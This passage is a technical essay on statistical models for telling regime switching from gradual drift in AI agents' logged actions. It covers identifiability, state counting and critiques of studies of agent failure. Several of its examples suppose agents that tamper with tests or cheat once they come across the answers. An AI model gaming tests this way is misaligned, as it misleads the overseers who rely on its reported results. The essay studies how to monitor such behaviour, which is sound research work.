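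With ten types of action and four regimes, *k* = 1 makes the left side 10, so three consecutive actions are enough. With yes-or-no warnings, the left side is only *k* + 1, so four regimes require *k* = 3, which means seven consecutive steps. The theorem assumes that the distribution over those steps is known exactly, which in practice would require an unlimited number of runs.

The proof divides the window into the middle step, the steps before it and the steps after it. Given the regime at the middle step, these three blocks are independent. A theorem by Joseph Kruskal then shows that three independent views of the same hidden state generally determine its probabilities, though two would not be enough.

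An older theorem by Petrie lists explicit conditions, one of which is that the transition matrix is nonsingular. For two regimes this means

*a*(1, 1) *a*(2, 2) − *a*(1, 2) *a*(2, 1) ≠ 0

The example agent gives 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.75. The agent that misbehaves at random gives exactly zero. Agents whose regimes hardly persist fall between the two. Their parameters are identifiable in theory, but estimating them could take an enormous number of runs.

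### When the next observation depends on the last

In a Markov-switching model, neighbouring observations depend on each other even when the regimes are known, so the three blocks are no longer independent. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proofs for HMMs do not carry over.

*On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* takes a different route. With *K* regimes and *T* steps there are *K*ᵀ possible sequences of regimes, and the distribution of the record is a mixture with one component for each sequence. A theorem from the 1960s shows that only one set of components can produce a given mixture if the components are linearly independent, which means that

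λ₁ *p*₁(*y*) + λ₂ *p*₂(*y*) + … = 0 for every record *y*

only when every λ is zero. The paper shows that this holds if each observation is normally distributed around a mean that depends on the regime and the previous observation, and if two conditions are met:

- For any two regimes, there is some previous observation after which they predict a different mean or variance. Their distributions for the first observation also differ.
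- The mean and variance are analytic functions of the previous observation. These are functions so smooth that their values on any small interval fix their values everywhere.

The earlier model of a warning score meets both conditions, since its predictions are linear and always differ between the two regimes. The requirement of analytic functions excludes regimes that match over a whole range of observations but differ elsewhere. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a regime in which an agent is disposed to cheat but acts normally until it comes across the answers.

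Results from 2026 extend the theorem. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues allow each observation to depend on several earlier ones. They also show that the data determine the number of regimes, and that the regimes may follow any process, not only a Markov chain. Hulsman and colleagues add effects within a step, as when an agent's command affects the length of the output logged at the same step. They also replace normally distributed noise with a wider class that includes skewed distributions. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for the autoregressive part of recurrent switching models.

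All of these theorems concern continuous observations, such as warning scores or activations. For logged action types that depend on the previous action as well as the regime, results exist only for certain cases.

### Assuming regimes and finding them

These theorems all assume that a switching model produced the data. Hulsman and colleagues explicitly assume that the mechanisms are stable within each regime and that switches account for all structural change over time, which is very nearly the regime hypothesis itself. If an agent actually drifts, the theorems do not apply, but the fitting algorithm still returns the closest switching model.

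The number of regimes is a partial exception. Allman and colleagues assume it is known, but Balsells-Rodas and colleagues do not, and their family of models includes those with one regime. A mean-reverting process measured exactly is such a model, so an observer with unlimited data could tell that it had only one regime. But a monitor's score is a noisy measurement, and under noise the whole history of scores helps to predict the next one, as it does in the Kalman filter. Ordinary drift therefore falls outside the family, and the theorem no longer guarantees that a fitted model will be free of spurious regimes.

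### Counting the regimes

The usual likelihood-ratio test is not valid for deciding whether data come from one regime or two. It fits a model of each kind, doubles the gain in log-likelihood from adding the second regime, and checks whether the result is larger than chance would explain by comparing it with a chi-squared distribution that depends only on the number of extra parameters.

Suppose an agent has only one regime, with warnings at 20% of steps. A two-regime model can match it by giving both regimes a 20% warning rate, in which case the transition probabilities have no effect. It can also match it by making the second regime unreachable, in which case that regime's warning rate has no effect. The chi-squared distribution applies only when the data determine every parameter. Here they don't, and the fitting algorithm can adjust the undetermined parameters to fit chance clusters of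 warnings, so the test tends to find a second regime too often. A sounder method is to simulate many data sets from the fitted one-regime model, fit both models to each, and measure how much the second regime improves the fit by chance.

Many researchers instead use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters:

BIC = −2 log *L* + *p* log *n*

Here *L* is the likelihood, *p* the number of parameters and *n* the number of observations, and the model with the lowest value is chosen. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a smaller penalty of 2*p*.

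Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, tested both criteria on simulated data resembling animal movements. The data always came from two states. In every scenario except a benchmark, the researchers added one feature that the fitted HMMs ignored. They then used each criterion to choose among models with two to five states. Each scenario had 100 data sets of 5,000 observations.

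| Feature that the HMM ignored | Possible equivalent in agents | BIC chose two states |
|---|---|---|
| None (benchmark) | | 100% |
| Outliers in 0.5% of observations | A tool that occasionally returns a huge output | 30% |
| Heavy-tailed emissions in one state | Warning scores with rare extreme values | 0% |
| Switching that depends on the time of day | Switching that depends on the stage of the task | 14% |
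| Differences between individuals | Differences between tasks | 79% |
| Dwell times that are not geometric | A fixed number of retries | 0% |
| Switching that depends on the last two states | An agent less likely to leave a regime it has just entered | 2% |
| Slow drift within each state | Gradual loss of focus within each regime | 5% |

When BIC was wrong, it nearly always chose three states. AIC did worse, choosing the right number of states in only 37% of data sets even in the benchmark. The last row shows a simple version of the hybrid hypothesis, in which the average level in each state wandered slowly. BIC mistook this wandering for a third state in 95% of data sets, and AIC chose five states in 72%.

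More data would not have helped. In these models a third state adds six parameters, so with 5,000 observations BIC selects it only if it raises the log-likelihood by about 26, or 0.005 per observation. With 50,000 observations, the required gain is less than 0.001 per observation. The gain from compensating for a misfit grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm, so given enough trajectories, BIC will select an extra state for almost any model that is slightly wrong.

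A third criterion, the integrated completed likelihood, favours states with clearly different emissions. It selected two states in over 90% of data sets in most scenarios, but not in those with outliers or heavy tails. Pohle and colleagues warn that it can miss real states that look alike, such as resting and foraging in an animal. Honest debugging and tampering with tests may look just as similar in a log of action types. Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal criterion could work in every case, and recommend combining the criteria with expert knowledge and checks of the model's fit.

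Assuming the wrong emission distribution also makes the labels of individual steps less accurate. Suherlan, Porcu and Maruotti (2026), in *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, simulated four regimes and made some observations atypical by giving them a much wider spread than usual. They scored agreement between the true and estimated regimes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. An HMM with normal emissions scored 0.97 on clean data, 0.68 when 5% of observations were atypical, and 0.44 when 15% were. An HMM whose emissions allowed for atypical observations still scored 0.96 in the worst case.

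Hulsman and colleagues found an even larger effect with three regimes. A method that assumes normal noise labelled 94% of steps correctly when the noise was normal. On data with skewed noise and nonlinear effects, its accuracy fell to 38%, not much better than guessing, while their more flexible method reached 97%. This is a reason to check whether the emission model fits within each regime before asking how many regimes an agent has.

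### Dwell times and their imitators

The number of regimes also depends on what a researcher counts as a regime. Hoover and colleagues replace a hidden semi-Markov model (HSMM) with a larger HMM. The HMM matches the HSMM exactly if every dwell time has a maximum or a geometric tail, and as closely as desired otherwise. In the earlier example, the HSMM has two regimes and the HMM has seven states, but they fit any data equally well.

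When adding a state improves BIC, the reason may be that a regime has a typical length. If two fitted states have nearly the same emissions and one regularly leads to the other, it usually makes more sense to treat them as a single regime.

Modelling dwell times explicitly helps only a little. In a second simulation by Suherlan and colleagues, three regimes had overlapping emissions and dwell times far from geometric. A model that ignored the order of the observations scored 0.76 for agreement with the true regimes, an HMM 0.93 and an HSMM 0.94. Most of the gain came from assuming that regimes persist, which both the HMM and the HSMM do. Where the emissions were clearer, the HSMM improved on the HMM by 0.01 or less, provided that both allowed for atypical observations.

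An HSMM can also outperform an HMM even when time spent in a regime has no real effect on the chance of leaving it. Suherlan and colleagues fitted models with two regimes to daily air pollution near Milan and tested them on later years. The best HSMM beat the HMM by 239 units of log-likelihood, apparently because the chance of leaving a regime fell with the time already spent there. But an HMM whose transition probabilities changed with the month beat the HSMM by another 86 units, so the seasons probably explained at least part of that apparent effect. The stage of the task could produce a similar apparent effect in agents, since an agent usually reads files early in a run and tests its work later.

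Merging two regimes has a similar effect. Suppose half of all stretches come from a regime with an exit probability of 0.5 and half from one with 0.1, and an analyst treats them as one regime. The combined exit probability starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.12 after five steps, even though it stays constant within each regime. It falls because most of the stretches still going are from the more persistent regime. Differences between tasks can produce the same decline.

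### Runs that end too soon

When a run ends while the agent is still in a regime, the observed dwell time is too short. In the HMM example, misbehaviour lasts five steps on average. If an agent starts misbehaving with three steps left before its step limit, the observed stretch will average 2.4 steps. If every step has a 10% chance of ending the run, the average is 3.6 steps. Leaving out the unfinished stretches does not fix this, because short stretches are more likely to finish before the run ends.

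The HSMM likelihood already allows for an unfinished last stretch. But it assumes that the end of the run gives no information about the dwell time, except that the stretch lasted at least that long. This is doubtful for agents. An agent that has just tampered with the tests may declare the task finished immediately, and an operator may stop a run because the agent is misbehaving. In such cases the model should treat the end of the run as an event whose probability depends on the regime.

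The identifiability result of Suherlan and colleagues requires each sequence to begin when a regime begins. This is a reasonable assumption for a complete log, but not for one that starts after an operator has resumed a half-finished run. Even when this holds, the data cannot distinguish between dwell times that are longer than the longest run. If no run exceeds 15 steps, for example, a regime that would have lasted 16 steps looks the same as one that would have lasted 20.

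### Slow change that looks like switching

An HMM can represent gradual drift as a series of small steps, with one state for each step. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, for example, Guan (2026) split several years of Reddit posts into 35 periods and of Yelp reviews into 56, trained separate classifiers on each period, and fitted an HMM to the sequence of the classifiers' weights. The models with the best BIC had 11 states for Reddit and 16 for Yelp, or roughly three periods per state.

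Classifiers did better on data from other periods in their own HMM state, which suggested that the states were meaningful. On Reddit, the gap between same-state and different-state pairs was 0.109 on a standard measure of accuracy. But when Guan cut the timeline into 11 blocks of equal length instead, the gap was still 0.104. On Yelp, the gap was 0.018 with the HMM's states and 0.017 with equal blocks. The HMM's particular boundaries therefore contributed less than a tenth of the advantage.

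Guan suggests that equal blocks do so well because each timeline has a few large shifts that any division into blocks would catch. Steady drift would also explain the result, since periods in the same block are close in time. A smaller gap, 0.027 on Reddit, remained when Guan compared pairs of periods that were equally far apart. This suggests that the data changed faster at some times than at others, though not necessarily in jumps. Anyone who fits an HMM to an agent's trajectories could easily run the same check with equal blocks.

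Gradual change can also produce a real jump in behaviour when a slowly changing variable crosses a threshold. For example, the text an agent has to read grows at every step. If the software discards the oldest text once the total length reaches a limit, the agent's instructions may disappear in a single step.

To put numbers on this, let *x* rise by 0.1 per step, and let the probability of a warning be

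0.1 + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*x* − 2)))

so that it climbs from 10% to 60% around *x* = 2. The number *s* sets how steep the climb is. When *s* is 1, the middle 80% of the climb takes about 44 steps, and the record looks like drift. When *s* is 20, it takes about two steps, and the record looks like a switch. The hidden variable moves in exactly the same way in both cases. To tell a threshold from a regime, a researcher needs some measurement of *x* before the crossing, and warnings alone do not supply one.

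If the slow variable wanders at random, it may cross the threshold many times, and the distribution of dwell times can help distinguish this drift from regime switching. A random walk that moves up or down one unit with equal probability at each step returns to its starting level within two steps half of the time, but about 8% of the time it takes more than 100 steps to return. A regime with geometric dwell times and a mean of five steps would almost never last that long. Many short stretches and a few extremely long ones therefore suggest a threshold, although a mixture of regimes with different exit probabilities could look similar in a small sample.

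Switching can also be mistaken for slow change. The correlation between observations shrinks by a fixed fraction per step in an HMM or a mean-reverting process, but fades much more slowly in a process with long memory. With the earlier coefficient of 0.75, the correlation between latent states 20 steps apart is 0.003. In a long-memory process whose correlation falls as the distance to the power −0.4, it is still 0.30 at that distance.

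The economists Diebold and Inoue showed in 2001 that regime switching is easy to mistake for long memory, even in very long records, as long as switches are rare relative to the length of the record. Agent runs may often meet that condition. If the chance of a switch is 2% per step, a run of 50 steps has about one switch on average. The steps before the switch resemble one another, as do the steps after it, so dependence between steps seems to stretch across the whole run. An analyst who finds such dependence in single runs can't conclude from it that the agent drifted. Many runs help, since each can contribute its own switch.

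### Fifty-one parameters

Many of these problems would matter less if each run held plenty of data. An HMM with four regimes and ten types of action has 51 free parameters: 3 for the starting regime, 4 × 3 = 12 for the transition matrix and 4 × 9 = 36 for the emissions, because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. In an HSMM, each regime leads to one of three others, so the transitions take 4 × 2 = 8 parameters, but the dwell times require additional ones.

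| Model | Start | Moves between regimes | Dwell times | Emissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM | 3 | 12 | included in moves | 36 | 51 |
| HSMM, one parameter per dwell-time distribution | 3 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 51 |
| HSMM, two parameters per dwell-time distribution | 3 | 8 | 8 | 36 | 55 |
| HSMM, free dwell times up to 20 steps | 3 | 8 | 76 | 36 | 123 |
| Markov-switching model, each action depends on the previous one | 3 | 12 | included in moves | 360 | 375 |

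The last total leaves out the distribution of the first action in a run. An HSMM need not have more parameters than an HMM. Extra parameters come from leaving the shape of the dwell times free, or from letting each action depend on the one before it.

If regimes last about eight steps, a 40-step run has four finished stretches and one that the end of the run cuts off. A hundred such runs provide 4,000 actions for estimating the 36 emission parameters, which is probably adequate. But they provide only 400 finished dwell times for the 76 parameters of the free distributions, or about five per parameter. Rare regimes have much less data. If misbehaviour occurs once in every twenty runs, a hundred runs contain only five stretches from which to estimate everything about that regime.

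In simulations by Suherlan and colleagues, with about 275 stretches spread over three regimes, the HSMM with free dwell times placed 17% of the probability on the wrong durations. The HSMM whose dwell-time distributions had the correct shape and one parameter each misplaced 4%. Both estimated the average dwell time about equally well. For agents, it seems sensible to start with one or two dwell-time parameters per regime and to trust the estimated mean more than the shape of the distribution.

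Hulsman and colleagues ran into the same limit with real data. In 5,786 days of stock returns, they found two dominant regimes, which matched periods of low and high volatility. In monthly data, they could not find meaningful regimes with any method, which they attribute to having too few months.

### Steps and ramps in monkey neurons

Neuroscientists have had a version of this dispute. In 2015, Latimer and colleagues found that jumps described most of the monkey neurons they studied better than ramps did, but they compared only one model of each kind.

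Zoltowski, Latimer and colleagues returned to the question in 2019. They first gave both models a more realistic account of how neurons fire, and the stepping model was still the better fit for more neurons. They then changed only the ramping model, allowing a baseline level of activity and a nonlinear relation between the hidden ramp and the firing rate. After that, each model was the better fit for roughly the same number of neurons.

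For many neurons, the best-fitting ramp was also very noisy. A hidden variable that moves a long way at random within a short time is hard to distinguish from one that jumps, and the researchers concluded that the two categories may be less distinct than their names imply. If a regime model fits data from agents better than the simplest random walk does, that is therefore only weak evidence for regimes. The drift model needs to be built as carefully as the regime model, including a nonlinear link between the hidden distance and the agent's actions.

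### A fair test

A fair test of regimes against drift has to use a good model of each, compare the models on data that neither was fitted to, and check whether the data could have distinguished them at all.

1. Choose the models before looking at the results. They should include an HMM, an HSMM with few dwell-time parameters, and a drift model that can be mean-reverting and has a nonlinear link to the actions. If one model lets actions depend on the previous action or on the stage of the task, all of them should.
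2. Set aside some of the runs, preferably all the runs on certain tasks, and fit every model to the rest.
3. Compute the probability that each model gives to each action in the held-out runs, given the earlier actions in the same run. Add up the logarithms.
4. Let *G* be the total for the best switching model minus the total for the best drift model.
5. Simulate several hundred data sets of the same size from the fitted switching model. Fit all the models to each one, and compute *G* each time.
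6. Do the same with data simulated from the fitted drift model.

How demanding a held-out test is depends on which data are held out. Guan held out one random seed at a time, so the test classifiers came from the same periods as the training ones. States that only divide that particular timeline into segments would pass this test. Suherlan and colleagues used a much more demanding test, holding out whole years of pollution data and, in a second data set, all the data from some human subjects.

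Testing on held-out data also removes most of the advantage of having more parameters. For ten types of action, a drift model with one hidden quantity needs about 20 parameters, while the HMM with four regimes needs 51. The larger model will usually fit the training runs better, but fitting the noise in those runs doesn't help it predict new ones.

*G* is difficult to interpret without the simulations. Suppose *G* is 30 for the real runs, which favours switching. If data simulated from the switching model give values between 10 and 60, and data simulated from the drift model give values between −70 and −5, the result supports regimes. If the drift simulations instead range from −40 to 45, either model could easily have produced a value of 30.

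| Where the real *G* falls | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Only within the range of the switching simulations | Evidence for regimes over this kind of drift |
| Only within the range of the drift simulations | Evidence for drift over these kinds of regime |
| Within both ranges | The runs cannot separate the two hypotheses |
| Within neither range | Both models are wrong in some important way, and a hybrid or a missing variable is worth trying |

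Researchers can also run the simulations before they collect most of their data. They can fit the models to a small pilot sample, then increase the number and length of the simulated runs until the two ranges no longer overlap. If that takes more runs than they could feasibly collect, it would be better to measure something more informative than logged actions, for instance by restarting the agent several times from the same point.

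## Markov models fitted to logged agent actions

Researchers can fit two kinds of Markov model to a log of an agent's actions. In the first, the state at each step is recorded in the log, usually as the type of the latest action, and fitting the model means counting how often each type follows another. In the second, the state is hidden, as in an HMM. Most published work on agents uses the first kind. *A Trace-Based, Memory-Constrained Theory of Agentic AI* (Koohestani et al., 2025) describes a general method in which a function assigns each full configuration of the agent and its environment to one of a finite number of abstract states, and the agent's runs define the probabilities of moving between those states.

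A Markov chain fitted to observed actions has no hidden states, so it can give at most indirect evidence of a hidden regime. In a first-order chain, older actions don't help predict the next action once the latest one is known. If a hidden regime also affects the actions, older actions do help, because they are evidence about the regime. For the example agent that starts out normal, the chance of a warning under the HMM is 21.5% after one warning and 36.6% after two in a row, while a first-order chain must give the same figure in both cases. But drift also makes older actions informative, and so does an agent's habit of rereading its own log.

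### One state for each type of action

Cho and colleagues used a four-step method to fit Markov chains of observed actions to twelve public data sets of agents writing code, browsing websites or serving customers.

1. Convert each message in a run to a symbol, such as "search" or "edit".
2. Arrange all the runs in a tree that branches wherever two runs first differ.
3. Merge all the points in the tree that were reached by the same symbol.
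4. Delete any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The resulting model has one state per symbol, plus a starting state. The model for SWE-agent, a system in which a language model fixes reported software bugs, has 25 states for 24 symbols. Cho and colleagues used 2,000 of the 80,036 available SWE-agent runs, and 1,666 of the 2,000 failed.

They also fitted an HMM to each data set for comparison, setting its number of states to match the structure they had already found. The matching number is therefore not independent confirmation of that structure, although they treat it as such. An HMM with 25 states and 24 symbols can give each symbol its own state, in which case the states aren't really hidden. They scored each HMM on whether it could reproduce the sequences at all, not on how probable it made them, so the comparison doesn't test for regimes.

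### What counts as a sudden failure

Cho and colleagues report that 1,292 of 1,329 SWE-agent failures (97%) were sudden, as were all failures on SWE-smith, another set of coding runs. Whether this is strong evidence for regimes, or at least for abrupt losses of the task, depends on what the study would have counted as gradual.

The paper defines gradual failure as a progressive loss of replay fitness but gives no minimum size for that loss. Replay fitness is the share of a run's symbols for which the fitted machine has a transition, or *k*/*T* if it has one for *k* of the run's *T* symbols. The machine has a transition for any pair of neighbouring symbols that occurred at least twice in the training runs. Since most of those runs were failures, the machine includes the usual transitions of failing agents.

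Average fitness on new SWE-agent runs was 0.999, a loss of less than a tenth of a step over an average run of 87 steps. Cho and colleagues note that successful and failed runs both replay perfectly, and that fitness predicts failure no better than chance.

Suppose an agent gradually gets stuck, so that edits make up 20% of its actions at the start of a run and 90% at the end. Every pair of neighbouring actions would still be common in the training data, so fitness would stay at 1 throughout and the method would not count the failure as gradual. Cho and colleagues describe sudden failure as an "abrupt state change", but the state in this machine changes whenever the agent does something different, so a state change doesn't show a change of regime. The method could hardly have found gradual failures even if every failure were gradual, so the 97% figure is not evidence for regimes.

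The same data provide somewhat better evidence for distinct patterns of failure. The researchers divided the 1,666 failed runs into two clusters. In one, which contained 44% of the failures, agents got stuck in editing loops and runs averaged 99 steps. In the other, runs averaged 29 steps and nearly always ended with the agent submitting a wrong answer. The clusters scored 0.885 for separation, where 1 is the maximum.

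However, the researchers fixed the number of clusters at two in advance. The same procedure gave a fairly high score of 0.759 on SWE-smith, even though one of the two clusters there contained a single run. The clusters also describe whole runs, so they don't show whether an agent stuck in a loop entered it gradually or all at once.

### Early divergence and quick recovery

On SWE-agent, the states visited in successful and failed runs first diverged at 8.7% of the run's length, or around step 8 of an average run. On SWE-smith, they diverged at 15.4%. These figures come from comparing groups of runs on different tasks, and agents may well begin hard tasks differently from easy ones, so the divergence does not necessarily mark the point where failing agents go wrong.

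Lee's data suggest that success depends heavily on the task. Of 2,286 combinations of model and task with three runs each, 65% failed all three times and 12.5% succeeded all three times. Within the same model and task, successful and failed runs did not differ detectably in their first half. Even the choice of first tool made no difference, as runs that began with the less common choice succeeded 51.3% of the time. The early divergence on SWE-agent therefore probably reflects the tasks more than the moment of failure.

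Cho and colleagues also found eight states on SWE-agent that are typical of failure but from which runs can return to a successful path. Runs did so within two steps 95.7% of the time, but the format of the logs makes this almost inevitable. After every action, the log records the environment's response as a message from the user, and these messages make up half of all symbols. An agent in the "edit" state is therefore in the "user message" state one step later, whatever it is doing. By this measure, the agent that built a website in the wrong folder for sixteen steps would have recovered many times.

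### How far back the memory goes

For these logs, it is more useful to ask whether older actions help to predict the next one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) includes a test for this in TraceToChain, a program that turns agents' logs into a Markov chain. The program describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. It then groups similar steps into states such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry", and counts the transitions between them. The chain also has two end states, success and failure, which it cannot leave once it enters them.

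The test compares a first-order chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two. It uses AIC:

ΔAIC = AIC(second order) − AIC(first order)

A negative value means that the extra memory improves the fit by more than the penalty for its extra parameters. TraceToChain also checks whether the chain correctly predicts the distribution of the number of steps to success, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It accepts the first-order chain only if it passes both checks.

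The memory test is necessary because a first-order chain can predict very well when agents finish while missing a large part of how their earlier steps affect later ones. When the researchers simulated 15 data sets from a second-order chain, the check on success times accepted the first-order model for all of them. The combined rule correctly rejected it each time, because ΔAIC was below −1,300. For all 30 data sets from a true first-order chain, the combined rule accepted the model.

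The paper also reports a good fit for simulated runs of seven agent frameworks, including ReAct and AutoGPT. The researchers derived transition probabilities from published summaries of the frameworks and generated the runs from a known process. With half of each framework's runs held out, the predicted share of runs that had succeeded by any given step was never off by more than 0.053. The lowest *p*-value on the check of success times was 0.78, well above the usual thresholds for rejecting a fit. These results show that the program can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but not that real agents behave like one. The paper leaves real logs to future work.

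Cho and colleagues give figures from which one can roughly estimate the result for real SWE-agent logs. They measured how uncertain the next symbol is, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Knowing one previous symbol left 1.06 bits of uncertainty, and knowing two left 0.80. Over the 22,288 symbols in their test runs, the improvement in fit is worth about

2 × 0.26 × ln 2 × 22,288 ≈ 8,000

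on the scale of AIC. A second-order chain needs a set of probabilities for each of the 51 observed pairs of symbols, instead of one for each of 25 states. That adds about 600 parameters, for a penalty of about 1,200. By TraceToChain's rule, the first-order chain fails easily.

This is not yet a sign of hidden regimes. Actions and user messages alternate, so the symbol just before any action is nearly always "user message". The agent's own previous action is two symbols back, so a chain must be at least second-order to condition on it.

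Including a third preceding symbol reduced the uncertainty only from 0.80 to 0.79 bits. That symbol is another user message, so it was unlikely to help much, and the small reduction is weak evidence that agents' behaviour has little memory. Testing whether the action before last matters would require four symbols, and the published figures stop at three.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the memory is longer. On SWE-agent, a chain that used one previous symbol predicted the next symbol correctly 65.7% of the time, compared with 85.0% for a neural network that could use up to 50. Part of the gain comes from the agent's previous action, and part may come from the network's greater flexibility, so it's unclear how much is due to long memory. A simpler model that used seven previous symbols had an average prediction error of 0.69 bits, compared with 1.07 for the one-symbol chain and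 0.51 for the network.

Some of this memory must come from the stage of the task. On SWE-agent, actions were most varied in the first third of a run, least varied in the middle and somewhat more varied at the end. In eight of the ten data sets with such figures, actions were less varied at the end than at the start. An HMM fitted to these logs would probably pick out reading, editing and testing before it picked out any misbehaviour.

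### Three hidden states in a long conversation

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, fitted a hidden Markov model and used the data to help choose the number of states. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to answer reading-comprehension questions in one long conversation and to solve programming problems in another. All earlier answers stayed visible in the conversation. Each answer was scored as right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer depended on a hidden state and on which set the question came from. The study measured correct answers in a conversation, rather than failure or misbehaviour in an agent that acts on its environment.

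The researchers fitted models with one to four states to the first 70% of each conversation. They then computed the log probability that each model assigned to the outcomes in the remaining 30%. A model with one state treats all answers as independent.

| Conversation | One state | Three states | Which model gave the outcomes a higher probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reading | −72.427 | −72.215 | Three states, by 1.24 to 1 |
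| Claude, programming | −21.539 | −23.047 | One state, by 4.5 to 1 |
| GPT-5.2, reading | −70.203 | −70.379 | One state, by 1.19 to 1 |
| GPT-5.2, programming | −25.633 | −25.363 | Three states, by 1.31 to 1 |

They used three states for the two conversations where extra states helped. A fourth state improved the scores by only 0.003 and 0.022, but the gains from three states are also tiny. In the earlier example, three warnings in a row favoured two regimes over one by about ten to one, whereas here a whole stretch of conversation favours three states over one by less than 1.4 to one.

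The fitted states look much more convincing than the scores, and anyone shown only the states would think that Claude had good and bad spells. In Claude's reading conversation, the three states had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The chance of staying in each state from one question to the next was between 94% and 98%, which implies average stays of about 45, 21 and 16 questions.

The researchers also refitted the three-state model after shuffling the outcomes at random, which destroys any real spells. Yet the estimated reliability barely changed, from 0.893 to 0.889, and the width of its 95% interval rose only from 0.218 to 0.228. The paper gives no predictive scores for the shuffled data, which would have been a more direct test.

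The HMM's intervals were much wider than those of models that assume independence. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues argue from this that such models understate the uncertainty about reliability, but the extra width may come from having extra states. In a simulation where answers were independent, the three-state model's interval was 0.146 wide, compared with 0.026 for a model that assumed independence. In another simulation, with real and persistent states, the HMM improved the predictive score by 21 units, about a hundred times the gain in Claude's conversation. The simulated scores were about ten times as large overall, which accounts for only part of the difference.

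The study did not fit a drift model, and a hidden Markov model can also represent a slow decline as a few distinct levels. So even a large gain would not have shown whether the change was sudden or gradual.

### What the 22.7 points can tell us

Lee's evidence for drift comes from agents using tools and concerns task failure. Lee counts a tool call as on the usual path if more than half of the successful runs on that task by other model families used the same tool. Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, Lee regressed whether the second call strayed from the path on whether the first one had. The slope was 0.227, the 22.7-point rise described earlier. It was 0.247 in runs that failed and 0.207 in runs that succeeded.

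The regression used trajectory fixed effects, comparing each call with the average for its own run. The result therefore can't come merely from some runs straying more than others throughout. This adjustment also lowers the slope somewhat in short runs. With about 23 pairs per run, a chain with a true difference of about 28 points would give an estimate near 23 points.

With that correction left aside, the slope for a yes-or-no variable is simply a difference between two probabilities:

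slope = P(stray after a stray call) − P(stray after a usual call)

Any process with the right two probabilities gives the right slope. Here are three that do, though they describe very different agents.

- **Visible chain.** Only the last call matters. The agent strays with probability 18% after a usual call and 41% after a stray one.
- **Hidden regimes.** The agent switches between two regimes with the transition probabilities of the earlier example, so it spends 20% of its time in the second. It strays at 12% of calls in the first regime and 70% in the second. Given the regime, one call has no effect on the next.
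- **Smooth drift.** The chance of straying climbs from zero at the start of the run to 70% at the end, in proportion to the square of the share completed. Again, one call has no effect on the next.

| | Stray after a usual call | Stray after a stray call | Extra chance of a stray call five calls later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible chain | 18% | 41% | Less than 0.1 points |
| Hidden regimes | 18% | 41% | 7 points |
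| Smooth drift, run of 100 calls | 18% | 42% | 23 points |
| Lee's data | 18% | 41% | Not reported |

With hidden regimes, the covariance between neighbouring calls is (0.70 − 0.12)² × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.040. The agent strays on 23.6% of calls overall, so the variance is 0.236 × 0.764 = 0.180. The slope is 0.040 / 0.180, or 0.22.

In the visible chain, the effect of a stray call fades quickly and does not compound, contrary to Lee's interpretation of the slope. A stray call raises the chance of straying by 22.7 percentage points at the next call, 5.2 points at the second and 1.2 points at the third.

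The last column of the table suggests an easy improvement, measuring the effect at longer distances. If the effect disappeared within three calls, persistent regimes and slow drift would both be unlikely. An effect that lasted longer would rule out the visible chain. Even then, regimes and drift could be hard to separate, because the effect of a mean-reverting drift can fade at exactly the same rate as that of hidden regimes.

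One of Lee's own examples suggests that the effect sometimes lasts. An agent had to create a milestone on GitHub, a site for sharing code, from a file of data. It succeeded in one run with six calls. In a failed run, it made the same first five calls but then fetched a web page instead of writing the file. It made 32 more stray calls and never returned to the task. If each stray call had only a 41% chance of leading to another, the probability of a streak that long would be less than one in a trillion.

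So in this run, at least, something that lasted longer than the previous call affected the agent's behaviour. It looks much more like a switch than drift, though Lee presents it as an example of compounding drift. A hidden regime could be the cause, but the web page itself may also have misled the agent, and that would be visible in the log. The example was also far from typical, since the difference between the successful and failed runs was more than ten times the average.

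### Why a switch can look gradual in Lee's measure

Lee has other evidence for drift, based on how closely the tools used in a run match the usual set. The measure divides the number of tools in both sets by the number in either. It counts each tool once, however often the agent uses it, and keeps that tool in the count for the rest of the run.

This makes sudden changes look gradual. Suppose an agent has used all four tools in the usual set and no others, so its score is 1. It then abandons the task completely and tries a new, irrelevant tool at every fifth call. Its score falls in steps to 0.8, 0.67 and 0.57, even though the agent switched only once.

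Agents not finishing the job may also partly explain why most of the gap between successful and failed runs opened in the last quarter. The usual set often includes tools for the final steps, such as writing a file, and an agent that fails, for whatever reason, may never get far enough to use them, as in the GitHub example.

Lee also tested whether the first stray call decides a run's outcome. Runs that strayed early were no more likely to fail than runs that strayed late, which is good evidence that it usually does not. Runs that strayed early also matched the usual tools less well before their first stray call, by 0.158, and Lee takes this as a sign that they were already drifting.

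The difference may arise only because an agent that strays later has made more calls beforehand. If the usual set has five tools and an agent first strays at its third call, it has used at most two of them, so its score before that point is at most 0.4. An agent that first strays at its tenth call has had time to use all five. The scores would differ even if neither agent was drifting.

### The missing test on misbehaviour

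None of these studies fits an HSMM to agents' logs, and none compares a regime model with a drift model on steps labelled as misbehaviour. The closest to a study of misbehaviour is by Cho and colleagues, who trained a classifier to tell safe runs from unsafe ones in ATBench, a set of 1,000 labelled runs. The probability that the classifier ranks a random unsafe run above a random safe one is 0.894, where 0.5 is chance.

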